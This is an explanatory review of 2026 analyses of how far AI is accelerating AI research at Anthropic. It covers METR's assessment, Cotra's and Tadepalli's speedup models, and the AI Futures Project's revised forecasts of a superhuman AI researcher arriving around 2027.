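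*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes METR's review of the pace of progress inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. Over 11 weeks, a small team reviewed data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it.

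The doubling is uncertain. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) points out that outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

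A doubling of overall progress requires a much larger speedup of the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much larger in three steps:

1. Progress comes from both better software and more computing power for training. If only software speeds up, it has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. For example, suppose computing power normally grows fourfold a year and software efficiency sixfold, so effective compute grows 24-fold. Twice that pace means growth by a factor of 24 × 24 = 576. Computing power still supplies a factor of 4, so software has to supply 144, which is about 2.8 times its usual growth rate.
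2. Better software needs both researchers and experiments. If they matter equally and the computing power for experiments doesn't increase, researchers' output has to rise by the square of the software speedup. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the speedup is due to AI, Cotra puts the necessary rise at 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speedup has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, it might have to be about tenfold.

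Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times, close to Cotra's figure. But people often misjudge how much a tool helps them, and the calculation depends heavily on the assumption that researchers and experiments matter equally.

Cotra compares a tenfold speedup to living through ten days for each day that passes outside, which is very different from having a team of ten. With a λ of 0.5, a company would need a hundred times as many people to match that speedup by hiring. If Cotra is right, AI was already helping Anthropic the way a speed superintelligence would, even though the models didn't yet do the research alone.

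METR ruled out computing power for training as the explanation, but computing power for experiments is a separate input. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more computing power. In his model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. To double progress through labour alone, AI would have to make researchers about 3.5 times as productive. If the company also expands its research computing power in step, doubling both productivity and computing power is enough. Tadepalli calculates that accounting for this expansion reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half.

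The division of credit between the feedback loop's two inputs matters for takeoff because better AI software can be copied to every chip at almost no cost, while more research computing requires money, chips and electricity. If much of the acceleration came from additional chips, it will continue only as long as Anthropic can keep buying them at an increasing rate.

### A forecast of an explosion in 2027

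The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts earlier five days after METR published its assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all say that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, even the earliest forecast among them, Daniel Kokotajlo's, gave only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

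They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Such a system would meet Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence, but not necessarily DeepMind's much higher standard of outperforming tens of thousands of experts.

The update combines several methods:

| Method | Predicted arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
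| Extend staff's reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research speedup from each gain in model capability | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of a software explosion | Sometime in 2027 |
| The group's full model, adjusted to fit METR's estimate | February 2027 |

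Most of these methods extend a recent trend without allowing for AI research to speed up further as it becomes more automated, so they may underestimate the pace of progress. But they aren't independent, because they rely heavily on data from one company over about a year, and none of the trend lines accounts for bottlenecks that haven't yet appeared in those data.

The full model does include feedback, and it changed considerably during 2026. By the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had begun using how much AI already sped up programmers to estimate when it would automate coding. They subtract one from the speedup factor and measure how long the remainder takes to double. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, and later twice as fast, the remainder has doubled from 0.5 to 1, and the next doubling would make them three times as fast.

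For the November forecast, the group kept only the simulated futures that matched its reading of METR's estimate, an AI-driven speedup of 1.7 times. But even the most aggressive version of the August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. The February 2027 date therefore comes from a small and unusual set of simulations. It also depends on how the acceleration began, since the predicted date moved later when the group also required a speedup of 1.2 times in May 2026.

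The forecasters say METR's assessment influenced them most, so their conclusion depends heavily on how much progress accelerated and how much of the acceleration was due to AI. If progress doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase on a logarithmic scale, AI sped up progress by a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7, which matches the group's figure. With METR's lower estimate of 1.4 and Tadepalli's share of about half, the factor is only about 1.2. That is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that, according to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026. It would have given the group little reason to change its forecast.
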